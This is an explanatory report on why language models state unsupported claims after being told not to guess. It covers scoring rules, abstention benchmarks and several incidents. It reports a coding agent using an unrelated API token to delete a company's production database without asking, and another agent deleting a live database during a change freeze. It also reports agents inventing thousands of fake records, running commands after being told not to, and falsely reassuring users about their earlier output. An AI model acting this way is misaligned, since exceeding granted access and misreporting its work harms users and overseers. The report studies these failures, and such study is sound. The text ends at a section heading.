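# Why language models guess or assume after being told not to

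## What counts as guessing after being told not to?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then turn it into an assistant using examples, human preferences or rewards, a stage called post-training. These assistants answer questions, summarise documents and, as agents, use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They also sometimes state things for which they have no basis, in the same fluent tone as everything else. Many users and developers therefore tell them not to guess, not to assume, or to say so when they do not know. From here on, "a ban on guessing" means any such instruction. Some developers put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

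In an invented exchange, a user preparing a plaque writes, "When did the Harrow Lane footbridge open? Don't guess." The assistant replies, "The footbridge opened on 14 June 1931." The user has attached no document, the assistant has not searched for the date, and its training data does not include it.

The date is a guess, meaning a specific claim (or, for an agent, an action) for which the model lacks adequate grounds, even if it turns out to be right. If several towns have a Harrow Lane and the assistant chose the one in Leeds without saying so, it also made an assumption, which is a detail the model supplies itself because the request or the evidence leaves it open. An incomplete request is one that omits a detail needed to do the task as the user intends.

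"Hallucination" is the looser word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it only for plausible but false statements, while Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mention a common broader definition, which covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The broader sense fits this subject better. Here it means a plausible statement, false or unsupported, that the model presents as fact. In that sense, the 1931 date is a hallucination even if the bridge did open that year. "Confabulation" is narrower and closer in meaning to "guess". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that a model produces without sufficient knowledge and that therefore tend to change when someone asks again.

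The assistant would have abstained if it had replied "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum. A model partially abstains if, for example, it says it doesn't know and then offers a tentative answer. The survey classes ignoring or reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), also counts a request for more context as abstention, so "which town do you mean?" would qualify. A model commits a false abstention when it declines a question it could have answered from what it knew or from what the user showed it. A model that declines every question never guesses but is useless, so researchers report coverage, the share of questions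 a model answers, alongside its errors.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model can be calibrated even if it has little knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Researchers measure either stated confidence, which is the probability of being right that a model reports in words or numbers, or an internal confidence signal, which they read from the model's output probabilities or its hidden activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer).

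### Five forms of the ban

| Form | Sample wording | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket ban | "Do not guess, assume or make anything up." | Whether it has adequate grounds, at a level nobody has stated |
| Permission to admit ignorance | "If you don't know, say 'I don't know'." | Whether it knows the answer |
| Supplied document only | "Answer from the attached contract and nothing else." | Whether the document supports the claim |
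| Order to ask | "If a detail is missing, ask me before you start." | Whether the request omits something that matters |
| Numerical level of certainty | "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure." | Whether its chance of being right exceeds the number |

Several of these instructions come from developers' advice. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for people who build on its Claude models, recommends explicitly permitting the model to admit uncertainty and claims that this can drastically reduce false information. It also suggests restricting the model to the documents provided, and warns that such techniques do not eliminate hallucinations entirely. OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models* has a sample system message that begins "Don't make assumptions about what values to plug into functions" and then tells the model to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

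The document-only form differs from the rest because it forbids some true statements. A model that correctly recalls a statutory notice period and adds it to a summary of the contract has not guessed in the ordinary sense, but it has gone outside the permitted evidence. Permission to admit ignorance is the weakest form, since it could be read literally as allowing the model to say it doesn't know without requiring it to. It still belongs with the others because people who write it mean that the model should not answer when it does not know.

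Only the numerical form says how sure is sure enough. The version that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 attaches a score to it. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the stated level. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth +0.2 on average and one with a 70% chance −0.2, so the model should give the former and withhold the latter. The 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues calls t the correctness threshold. It also concedes that users rarely specify such a number in real prompts, so the form matters mainly because it makes obedience measurable.

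### A standard for violations

Nobody can fully obey a blanket ban on assumptions. To answer the footbridge question at all, the assistant has to assume that the user wants English, uses the ordinary calendar, and is asking when the public can use the bridge, not when the ribbon-cutting is. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their theory excludes such errors because they can't be detected from the prompt and reply. OpenAI's sample code for weather forecasts has the same problem. The developer forbids assumptions about function values in the system message, but clearly wants some of them, because the description of the temperature unit includes an instruction to infer it from the location.

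This report counts a reply as violating a ban on guessing when it contains a detail that is material, unsupported and unflagged. A detail is material if a different value would change what the user does or concludes. It is unsupported if it lacks adequate grounds in the conversation, the supplied documents, tool results or the model's reliable knowledge. It is unflagged if nothing in the reply marks it as a guess. The date on the plaque meets all three conditions, but the choice of English is supported because the user wrote in English.

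"Adequate" is a matter of degree and depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. What counts as a flag is also not obvious. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) reports that for one open reasoning model, a grader that judged the content of each reply counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%.

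Even if the footbridge did open on 14 June 1931, the reply still violates the ban, because the ban covers any answer given without grounds, including a correct one. A model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, and a test that checks only whether answers are correct will count each lucky guess as a success. Asking the same question several times can expose some of these guesses. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the first author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If one of the dates had been right, the other two would still have cast doubt on whether the model knew it.

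It is harder to decide whether a model is guessing when it chooses a reasonable default and discloses it. In 2024 the research institute Ai2 described a case in which GPT-4 assumed the United Kingdom when answering a question that depended on the country. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) argues that in such cases a model should either ask or set out several possibilities. An answer that opens with "assuming you mean the UK" does neither, but the user can see the assumption and correct it, which seems good enough under a blanket ban on guessing. It is not good enough if the user told the model to ask when a material detail is missing. Similarly, an instruction to use only a given document rules out outside information even if the model labels it. Disclosure also loses most of its value once an agent has acted. If an agent has already deleted an old database, a note that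 it assumed the database was no longer in use is little help.

The third test is a false claim that the model held with high confidence. Suppose a wrong date for a well-known bridge appears on hundreds of web pages, and the model gives that date with 97% confidence after the user has forbidden guessing. Whether this is a violation depends on how often the model's other 97% claims are true. If 97 in 100 are true, its grounds were as good as they appeared and this is an ordinary mistake. If only 60 in 100 are true, its grounds were inadequate and the user received a guess, even though the model may have applied the instruction faithfully to a bad estimate. Telling these cases apart requires checking a batch of claims made at similar confidence, not just a single reply.

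### What compliance requires

A model can follow an instruction not to guess only if four conditions hold. Abstaining must be an available reply. Something in the model's computation must separate supported claims from unsupported ones. The model must have a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Finally, that estimate must govern what the model writes or does.

Moon gives a three-part version for numerical rules: abstention must be available, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. The four-step list also covers bans that don't include a number. It separates having an estimate from acting on it because the two rival explanations of the failure differ on this. One is that the model doesn't follow the instruction, and the other is that it follows the instruction well enough but misjudges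 what it knows, which is a calibration failure in a broad sense.

| Step | How it fails in the footbridge exchange | Explanation that places the failure here |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining is available | The model treats a date as the only acceptable kind of reply | Instruction following |
| The model notices the lack of support | Nothing distinguishes the 1931 date from dates it has good evidence for | Calibration |
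| The estimate is usable | The model puts the date at 95%, when such dates are right 10% of the time | Calibration |
| The model acts on the estimate | It puts the date at 10% and states it anyway | Instruction following |

Sometimes the user's instruction is at fault. The birthday prompt told DeepSeek-V3 to respond only with a day and a month if it knew the answer, but didn't say what to write if it didn't. A fair test tells the model how to abstain, though this can itself change the model's behaviour. In the small open models Moon tested, adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%, while a stricter threshold barely changed the rate.

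The model has to detect different things depending on the form of the ban. Wen and colleagues distinguish reasons to abstain that lie in the query, such as ambiguity or missing context, from reasons that lie in the model's own knowledge. An assistant could be good at detecting one kind and poor at detecting the other. For example, it might have learned the opening date of every footbridge in Leeds but fail to detect that the user never named the city. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found a separate direction in models' internal activations for each kind of reason. Shifting a model's activations along one direction also changed how often it abstained for the other kind of reason, so the two are not fully independent.

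There is evidence that the last step can work. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) modelled when GPT-4o, by now an old model, declined to answer. GPT-4o's calibrated confidence predicted whether it would abstain far better than question difficulty did, and at about 77% confidence it abstained half the time. This shows that a model can act on its confidence estimate, but not that it would move its cut-off because a user asked.

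Scores alone don't show why a model guessed. In 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave the rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. They interpreted this as overconfidence, a failure at the third step. But a model with accurate estimates that ignored the rule could get the same score. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter needs the model's estimate as well as its answer, and the obvious way to get the estimate is to ask the model how likely its date is to be right.

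*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) told fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no substantive answer. Models reported exactly 0 for 6.9% to 79.6% of their abstentions, with a median of 35.6%. Most of the models that broke the rule tended to write 1 instead, apparently as a yes-or-no flag. The study therefore excluded abstentions from its calibration scores and reported them separately as a measure of instruction following.

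## What happened in the best documented cases?

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The main source is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

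The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into credentials that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorises one program to give commands to another. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also authorised deleting volumes. The agent sent a single delete command without asking anyone, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume contained the production data, and Crane found that its backups had disappeared with it.

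Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The reply began by quoting a rule, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and continued "and that's exactly what I did." The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and it had not read Railway's documentation. It also quoted a second rule, which forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. (Git is a program that tracks changes to code.)

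The rule against guessing could have come from Cursor's own system prompt or from project rules, which the customer can add. Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, describe project rules as persistent, machine-readable directives in which developers set out a project's particular constraints. Crane calls the rules in the agent's reply consistent with both Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's project rules, but he prints neither text and doesn't say which one contained the line about guessing. The line more likely came from the project rules, because the agent introduced the git rule with "On top of that, the system rules I operate under", as if the first rule came from somewhere else, and a software vendor is unlikely to swear in its system prompt. The only public source for the line's exact wording is the agent's quotation of it.

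Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent did not break the second rule as written. The agent linked the deletion to that rule by analogy, calling it far worse than a force push, which is a git command that can overwrite other people's work. The ban on guessing does apply if the agent acted on the belief that the volume belonged only to staging. That belief was important to the decision, and the agent had no evidence for it. The agent could have checked before sending the command, and it didn't warn that it hadn't.

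Railway independently confirmed the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab prints the same command and agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He says the command went through an older route that deleted data immediately, while deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Crane and Railway had opposing interests, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered several levels of access and that this token had the broadest, though he conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

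PocketOS seems to have got its data back. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back up "with all their data", and explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. On 30 April, Ticong's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* (2026) still described a three-month gap and did not mention the recovery.

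Of the three companies whose products were involved, only Railway gave a public explanation in the days that followed. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, first told Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", and Railway then changed its system so that users could undo any deletion within 48 hours. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Live Science had asked Anthropic for comment and was awaiting a response when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

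Reports also differ on some of the timing. Crane dates the deletion to a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which matches the 24 April date given by Live Science and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* dates Crane's claims to that Friday, but according to Crane's own text he was writing on Saturday. Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours without knowing whether Railway could recover the data. The AI-generated summary that accompanies the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* turns this into a 30-hour outage.

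### What the agent's explanation is worth

Crane and much of the press called the agent's reply a confession. But Landymore warned that Crane's account depended heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis and was therefore "not wholly reliable". Live Science pointed out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation.

The main reason for caution is that the model wrote its explanation after the agent had sent the command, when Crane asked why it had done so. By then the model could draw on the rules, the earlier commands, the news that production data was gone, and a question that implied it was at fault. A different model that had never touched the database could have written much the same reply from the same transcript. The reply may describe the cause correctly, but it need not match the computation that produced the command.

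It also fits both of the rival explanations of why models guess. The agent may have ignored a serious doubt about the volume, or it may have been confident, without grounds, that the volume was safe to delete. An observer who wants to compare the two can write

odds after the reply = odds before the reply × P(reply | doubt ignored) / P(reply | false confidence),

where P(reply | doubt ignored) is the chance of getting such a reply if the first explanation is true, and P(reply | false confidence) is the chance if the second is. A model trained to be helpful and polite would probably apologise and quote the broken rule in either case. If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the reply leaves the odds where they were.

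Individual statements in the reply vary in how far anyone could check them.

| Statement in the agent's reply | What could confirm it | What Crane published |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked it to delete anything | The full transcript of the session | His own account, which agrees |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | A log of every file and page the agent opened | Only the delete command |
| Its rules banned guessing and destructive git commands | The system prompt and the project rules | A statement that the wording is consistent with them |
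| It guessed that the deletion would affect staging only | Reasoning text from before the command, or many reruns from the same point | Nothing apart from the reply |

The last row matters most for explaining the cause, but it has the weakest support. Reasoning text from before the deletion would be better evidence than the apology because the model would have written it without knowing the outcome. It would be better still to restore the session to the moment before the command and run it a hundred times with the ban on guessing and a hundred times without it. If the agent deleted the volume equally often in both sets, the rule had little effect on that decision. If it checked the volume first far more often with the rule in place, the April run was an exception to a rule that usually worked. This test would not show whether the agent had an accurate estimate of the risk.

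The reply also seems to overstate the agent's guilt. The agent wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given", although one of the two rules it quoted did not cover the action. Crane took this as an on-the-record admission, but it could equally be the kind of sweeping apology that angry questions tend to produce. Live Science mentions earlier studies in which AI agents were sycophantic towards users, though it doesn't claim that this happened here.

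The opposite error occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known lawsuit in federal court in New York, in which the lawyer Steven Schwartz submitted judicial decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The court's sanctions opinion of June 2023 quotes his conversation with the chatbot. When he asked whether one of the decisions was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. When he asked whether the others were fake, it replied that they were real too and that he could find them in the main legal databases. The quoted exchange includes no instruction against inventing cases, so it doesn't show a model breaking one, but it does show that a model's answer about its own earlier output can be as baseless as that output. Neither the false reassurance Schwartz received nor the apology Crane received explains how the original output came about.

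The PocketOS reply is still somewhat useful as a set of leads to check against the log. The quotation suggests that a rule against guessing was in the text available to the model when it answered, which makes it less likely that Cursor never loaded the rule. The claim about unread documentation is specific enough to test.

### Replit and Cursor, 2025

An earlier deletion, in July 2025, involved Replit, a service that builds and runs software with an AI agent. According to Ticong, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, reported that the agent had deleted a live database during a coding experiment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable" and later said the data had been restored. In posts at the time, which The Register covered, Lemkin wrote that he had ordered a freeze on all changes before the deletion. He also complained that the agent had filled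 a database with about 4,000 fictional people after he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to.

That second complaint is close to a direct test of an instruction not to invent, but it is less well documented than the first. Masad's response confirms the deletion, but the eleven warnings come from Lemkin's retelling. Their exact wording and place in the conversation matter because a model might treat an order not to create fake data as a ban on passing off invented records as real, or as a ban on any test data at all. Readers would need to see the messages to decide whether the agent disobeyed the order or misread it.

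The agent in Lemkin's case also made a false statement after the event. It confidently told him that he could not restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version. He tried it anyway and it worked.

Crane lists other incidents in his case against Cursor. In the one with the clearest instruction, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. Poor calibration can't explain this failure, because obeying the order didn't require the model to judge what it knew. A member of Cursor's team publicly attributed the failure to "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". In Plan Mode, the agent is supposed only to read files until the user approves its plan. So at least part of the fault lay in the software around the model, which should have blocked the commands whatever the model wrote.

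The same uncertainty applies to every case that involves a commercial agent. The user sees a single product, but it combines a model, a system prompt, project rules, earlier messages and code that decides which actions go through. The model cannot follow a rule that never reaches it. In the PocketOS case, the agent quoted the rule, so the rule probably reached the model. But the agent quoted it after the deletion, which does not show how prominent the rule was among everything else the model was processing at the time of the deletion.

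### Two questions put to chatbots, May 2025

The most complete record comes from Kalai and colleagues, who printed the entire prompt for their birthday question: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." DeepSeek-V3, which they used through the DeepSeek app on 11 May 2025, answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01" (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). The researchers withheld only the exact birthday, which they gave as "in Autumn". That rules out all three answers.

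The answers suggest that the model had no stored date. Three random dates would all differ about 99% of the time, while a model that had reliably stored the date would repeat it. The answer 1 January also suggests guessing, since many forms and databases use it as a default. The pattern of answers is much better evidence of guessing than the PocketOS reply, because it does not depend on the model's description of itself.

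The same paper gives a second example. The researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and added, "If you know, just say the number with no commentary." The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 6 or 7. The question contained all the information needed to answer it, but the models failed to count the letters correctly and still gave a number.

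Repeated requests for the birthday produced dates scattered across the year, which showed that they were guesses. DeepSeek-V3's letter counts, however, stayed within a narrow range, so a user who asked twice could easily have got the same wrong number both times and taken it as confirmation. Repeating a question can therefore expose a guess but can't confirm an answer, since agreement could come from knowledge or from a consistent mistake.

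The two examples show that a well-known model could repeatedly answer wrongly after a user had asked for an answer only if it knew. They don't show what the words "if you know" changed, because the researchers didn't ask the same questions without that condition and compare the answers. The researchers did ask three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation without the condition, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout all gave a wrong title and a wrong year. Those answers show models inventing details when they haven't been told not to, but the question and most of the models were different, so they can't serve as the missing comparison. The researchers used the examples to introduce a theory of why training encourages guessing, not to measure obedience.

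### Apple's "Do not hallucinate", 2024

There is no record of how Apple's model responded to its instruction not to hallucinate. In August 2024, people testing an early version of macOS 15.1 found plain-text prompts for Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, among the system's files. A Reddit user posted them, and The Verge and Ars Technica reported on them. One prompt, for email replies, gave the model a draft reply, some questions and the user's answers to them. It asked for an improved version of no more than 50 words and ended with "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information."

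Apple's instruction was more reasonable for this task than it sounds. The model had to combine a draft with a few supplied answers, so it could usually obey by leaving out anything they didn't contain, without judging what it knew about the world. Many people found the wording funny because it seemed to treat a basic weakness of the technology as something a model could simply stop doing. Apple also didn't rely on the instruction alone. A related prompt had the model pick out the questions in an incoming email and offer possible answers for the user to choose from, with the stated aim of reducing hallucination in the reply. The user could then supply the missing facts before the model wrote the reply.

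The files show what Apple's engineers wrote at that stage of testing, but not how often the model invented details, whether it would have invented more without the two sentences, or whether Apple kept those sentences in later versions.

The published ban was in a prompt for email replies, but people sometimes connect it with Apple Intelligence's later, well-publicised errors in a separate feature that summarises notifications. In December 2024 the BBC complained that the feature had shown a summary under the BBC's name falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple suspended summaries for news apps in January 2025. Without evidence that the summariser had the same instruction, its hallucinations don't count as examples of a broken ban.

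### Why cases cannot give a rate

Crane follows his list of incidents with the words "The pattern is clear." A list of failures can show that a problem recurs, but not how common it is, because nobody posts about an agent that checked which volume it was about to delete and then stopped. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let N be the number of sessions in which someone bans guessing, v the share of them in which the model breaks the ban, and q the share of those violations that become public. The expected number of public cases is then

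N × v × q.

Suppose there are five public cases and a million sessions. If one violation in 100 becomes public, there were about 500 violations, a rate of 0.05%. If only one in 10,000 becomes public, there were about 50,000, a rate of 5%. The five cases are consistent with both rates, even though one is 100 times the other. Nobody outside the companies knows the real number of sessions either.

A guess is also more likely to be publicized if it does more damage. A deleted database affects customers within hours and gives its owner good reason to complain in public, while a wrong opening date on a plaque might go unnoticed for years. Correct guesses almost never come to light. Public cases therefore heavily overrepresent agents with access to valuable systems, and they provide little evidence about ordinary questions and documents, where most guesses may well occur.

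Comparisons between models have the same problem. A popular coding agent can produce more public failures than an obscure one even if the popular agent is more careful. Crane stressed that PocketOS was using the best model available, to pre-empt the reply that he should have bought a better one. His case shows that a flagship model can fail this way, but not whether Claude Opus 4.6 fails more or less often than cheaper models would in the same position.

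People who describe an incident afterwards also choose which instructions to mention. A customer in a dispute with a supplier, or a lawyer facing sanctions, has a motive to remember the warning as clearer than it was, so a saved transcript is more reliable than a recollection. To estimate how often a model ignores an instruction not to guess, a researcher has to fix the questions and the wording of the instruction in advance, put them to the model many times, and count every reply, including those where it complies.

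## How often do models answer after being told to admit ignorance?

Several research groups have measured how often models answer after being told to admit ignorance, but few tested the same model both with and without the instruction. In those comparisons, the instruction usually reduced guessing, but much of it remained. Published rates range from a few per cent to over 90%, depending on the model, the kind of question and which replies the researchers include in the denominator.

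### Factual questions

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, asked 36 models 6,000 questions. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. One question in the set asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models had no documents or search tools, so they could draw only on what they had learned in training.

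The prompt told each model to give only the answer, with no explanation. If the model did not know, or needed more context or tools, it was to say so clearly, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The paper's main text describes this as an instruction to answer only if confident, but the prompt doesn't mention confidence or set a threshold for it.

A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance and then names two possible answers counts as not attempted, so a model can offer a flagged guess without penalty. The researchers then calculated

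hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 49 wrong and gave a partial answer or admitted ignorance on about 12. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 22 wrong and gave a partial answer or none to about 62.

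A model's hallucination rate differs from the chance that a given answer is wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, GPT-5 gave about 88 definite answers per 100 questions, and 49 of them (56%) were wrong. Haiku gave about 38, and 22 of them (58%) were wrong. An answer from Haiku was therefore about as likely to be wrong as one from GPT-5, even though Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third as high. Haiku's rate was lower because it declined much more often when it would otherwise have been wrong.

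After being told to admit ignorance, 35 of the 36 models still attempted at least 65% of the questions, though none of the 36 got more than 39% of all the questions right. Haiku, the exception, attempted 42%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so Astra didn't lower its rate simply by declining more questions of every kind. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

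Before Astra, OpenAI's models had become more accurate without guessing less. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a score of 20 on the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 therefore failed to answer 43 correctly and gave wrong answers to about 37 of those, a hallucination rate of 86%. GPT-5 had answered far fewer questions correctly, and its hallucination rate was slightly lower.

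The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score (the new name for the index) is 46. This implies that, of every 32 questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 22, a hallucination rate of about 69%.

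The same arithmetic gives only an upper limit for Claude Opus 5.5. Its net score at maximum effort is 48, and no setting of the model has an accuracy above 66%, so its rate is at most 18/34, or about 53%, give or take a few points for rounding. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, had a rate of 50% on the older version of the test, 14 points higher than an earlier Opus 4 model, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

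| Model and date | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), version 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), version 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

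The first three columns of numbers are counts per 100 questions, calculated from the published percentages and rounded. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ by 9 correct answers but by 17 wrong ones. Since both models got the same questions and instruction, the difference must come from how developers built and trained them. A user could reduce guessing more by changing models than by rewording the prompt.

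Jackson and colleagues did not publish an AA-Omniscience run without the instruction, so nobody can tell from their figures what the instruction changed. GPT-5 might have guessed on almost everything without it, or the instruction might have made no difference. The researchers also used models' results to make sure the questions were difficult. Ordinary users ask many easier questions, where a model has less occasion to guess.

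### Questions with no answer

A model may not know the coal coke figure even though somebody else does. Other questions have no definite answer for anyone, either because nobody has found one or because the question leaves something out. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, sorted them into six scenarios, and tested 20 models on them.

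| Scenario | Example of what the datasets contain |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | An unsolved problem or a future event |
| False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds |
| Stale | A fact that changed after the models' training ended |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma without a generally accepted choice |
| Underspecified context | A medical question without the patient's details |
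| Underspecified intent | A question that doesn't say which country it concerns |

In the main experiment, the researchers didn't tell models not to guess, so the results show how models behave without that instruction, unlike those of AA-Omniscience. The main measure was abstention recall, or how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall was close to perfect on one set of questions about unknowable things and close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, an open model, had the best averages. Model size hardly affected recall. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

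The best-known finding concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training normally helps. To create unanswerable questions in these subjects, the researchers took standard test problems and deleted everything before the final question. For example, a problem about a shopkeeper's apples might become "How many are left?", which has no correct answer. The reasoning models often made up the missing details and solved the resulting problem.

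More reasoning didn't reliably improve abstention. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 512, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Models expressed doubt more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, and some wrote that information was missing but then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't.

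The finding applies to training methods of early 2025 and doesn't necessarily hold for all reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra is also a reasoning model, but it guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Omniscience. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training reduces abstention. In one family of open models, abstention fell after the training stage that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. A developer who also rewarded abstention might get a different result.

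Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a system prompt that described when a model should not give a definite answer and encouraged it to abstain in those cases. Abstention rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, and precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly. They still doubt that such a prompt can fix what they call a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty.

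Their own result seems to me to count somewhat against so strong a conclusion.

A model that couldn't recognise unanswerable questions would respond to the prompt by abstaining more often on all questions, and its precision would fall. Precision held up, so the models must already have been able to recognise some unanswerable questions, and had answered them because nobody had told them not to. But the gain can't all come from being told not to guess, because the prompt also explained what kinds of question to look out for.

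The measurements have weaknesses too. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample. Its instructions included a label showing whether abstention was appropriate for the question, which could have influenced its judgments. The stale questions are also a poor test of guessing, because a model that names last year's office-holder may have had strong evidence for that answer when its training ended.

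### False details planted in medical cases

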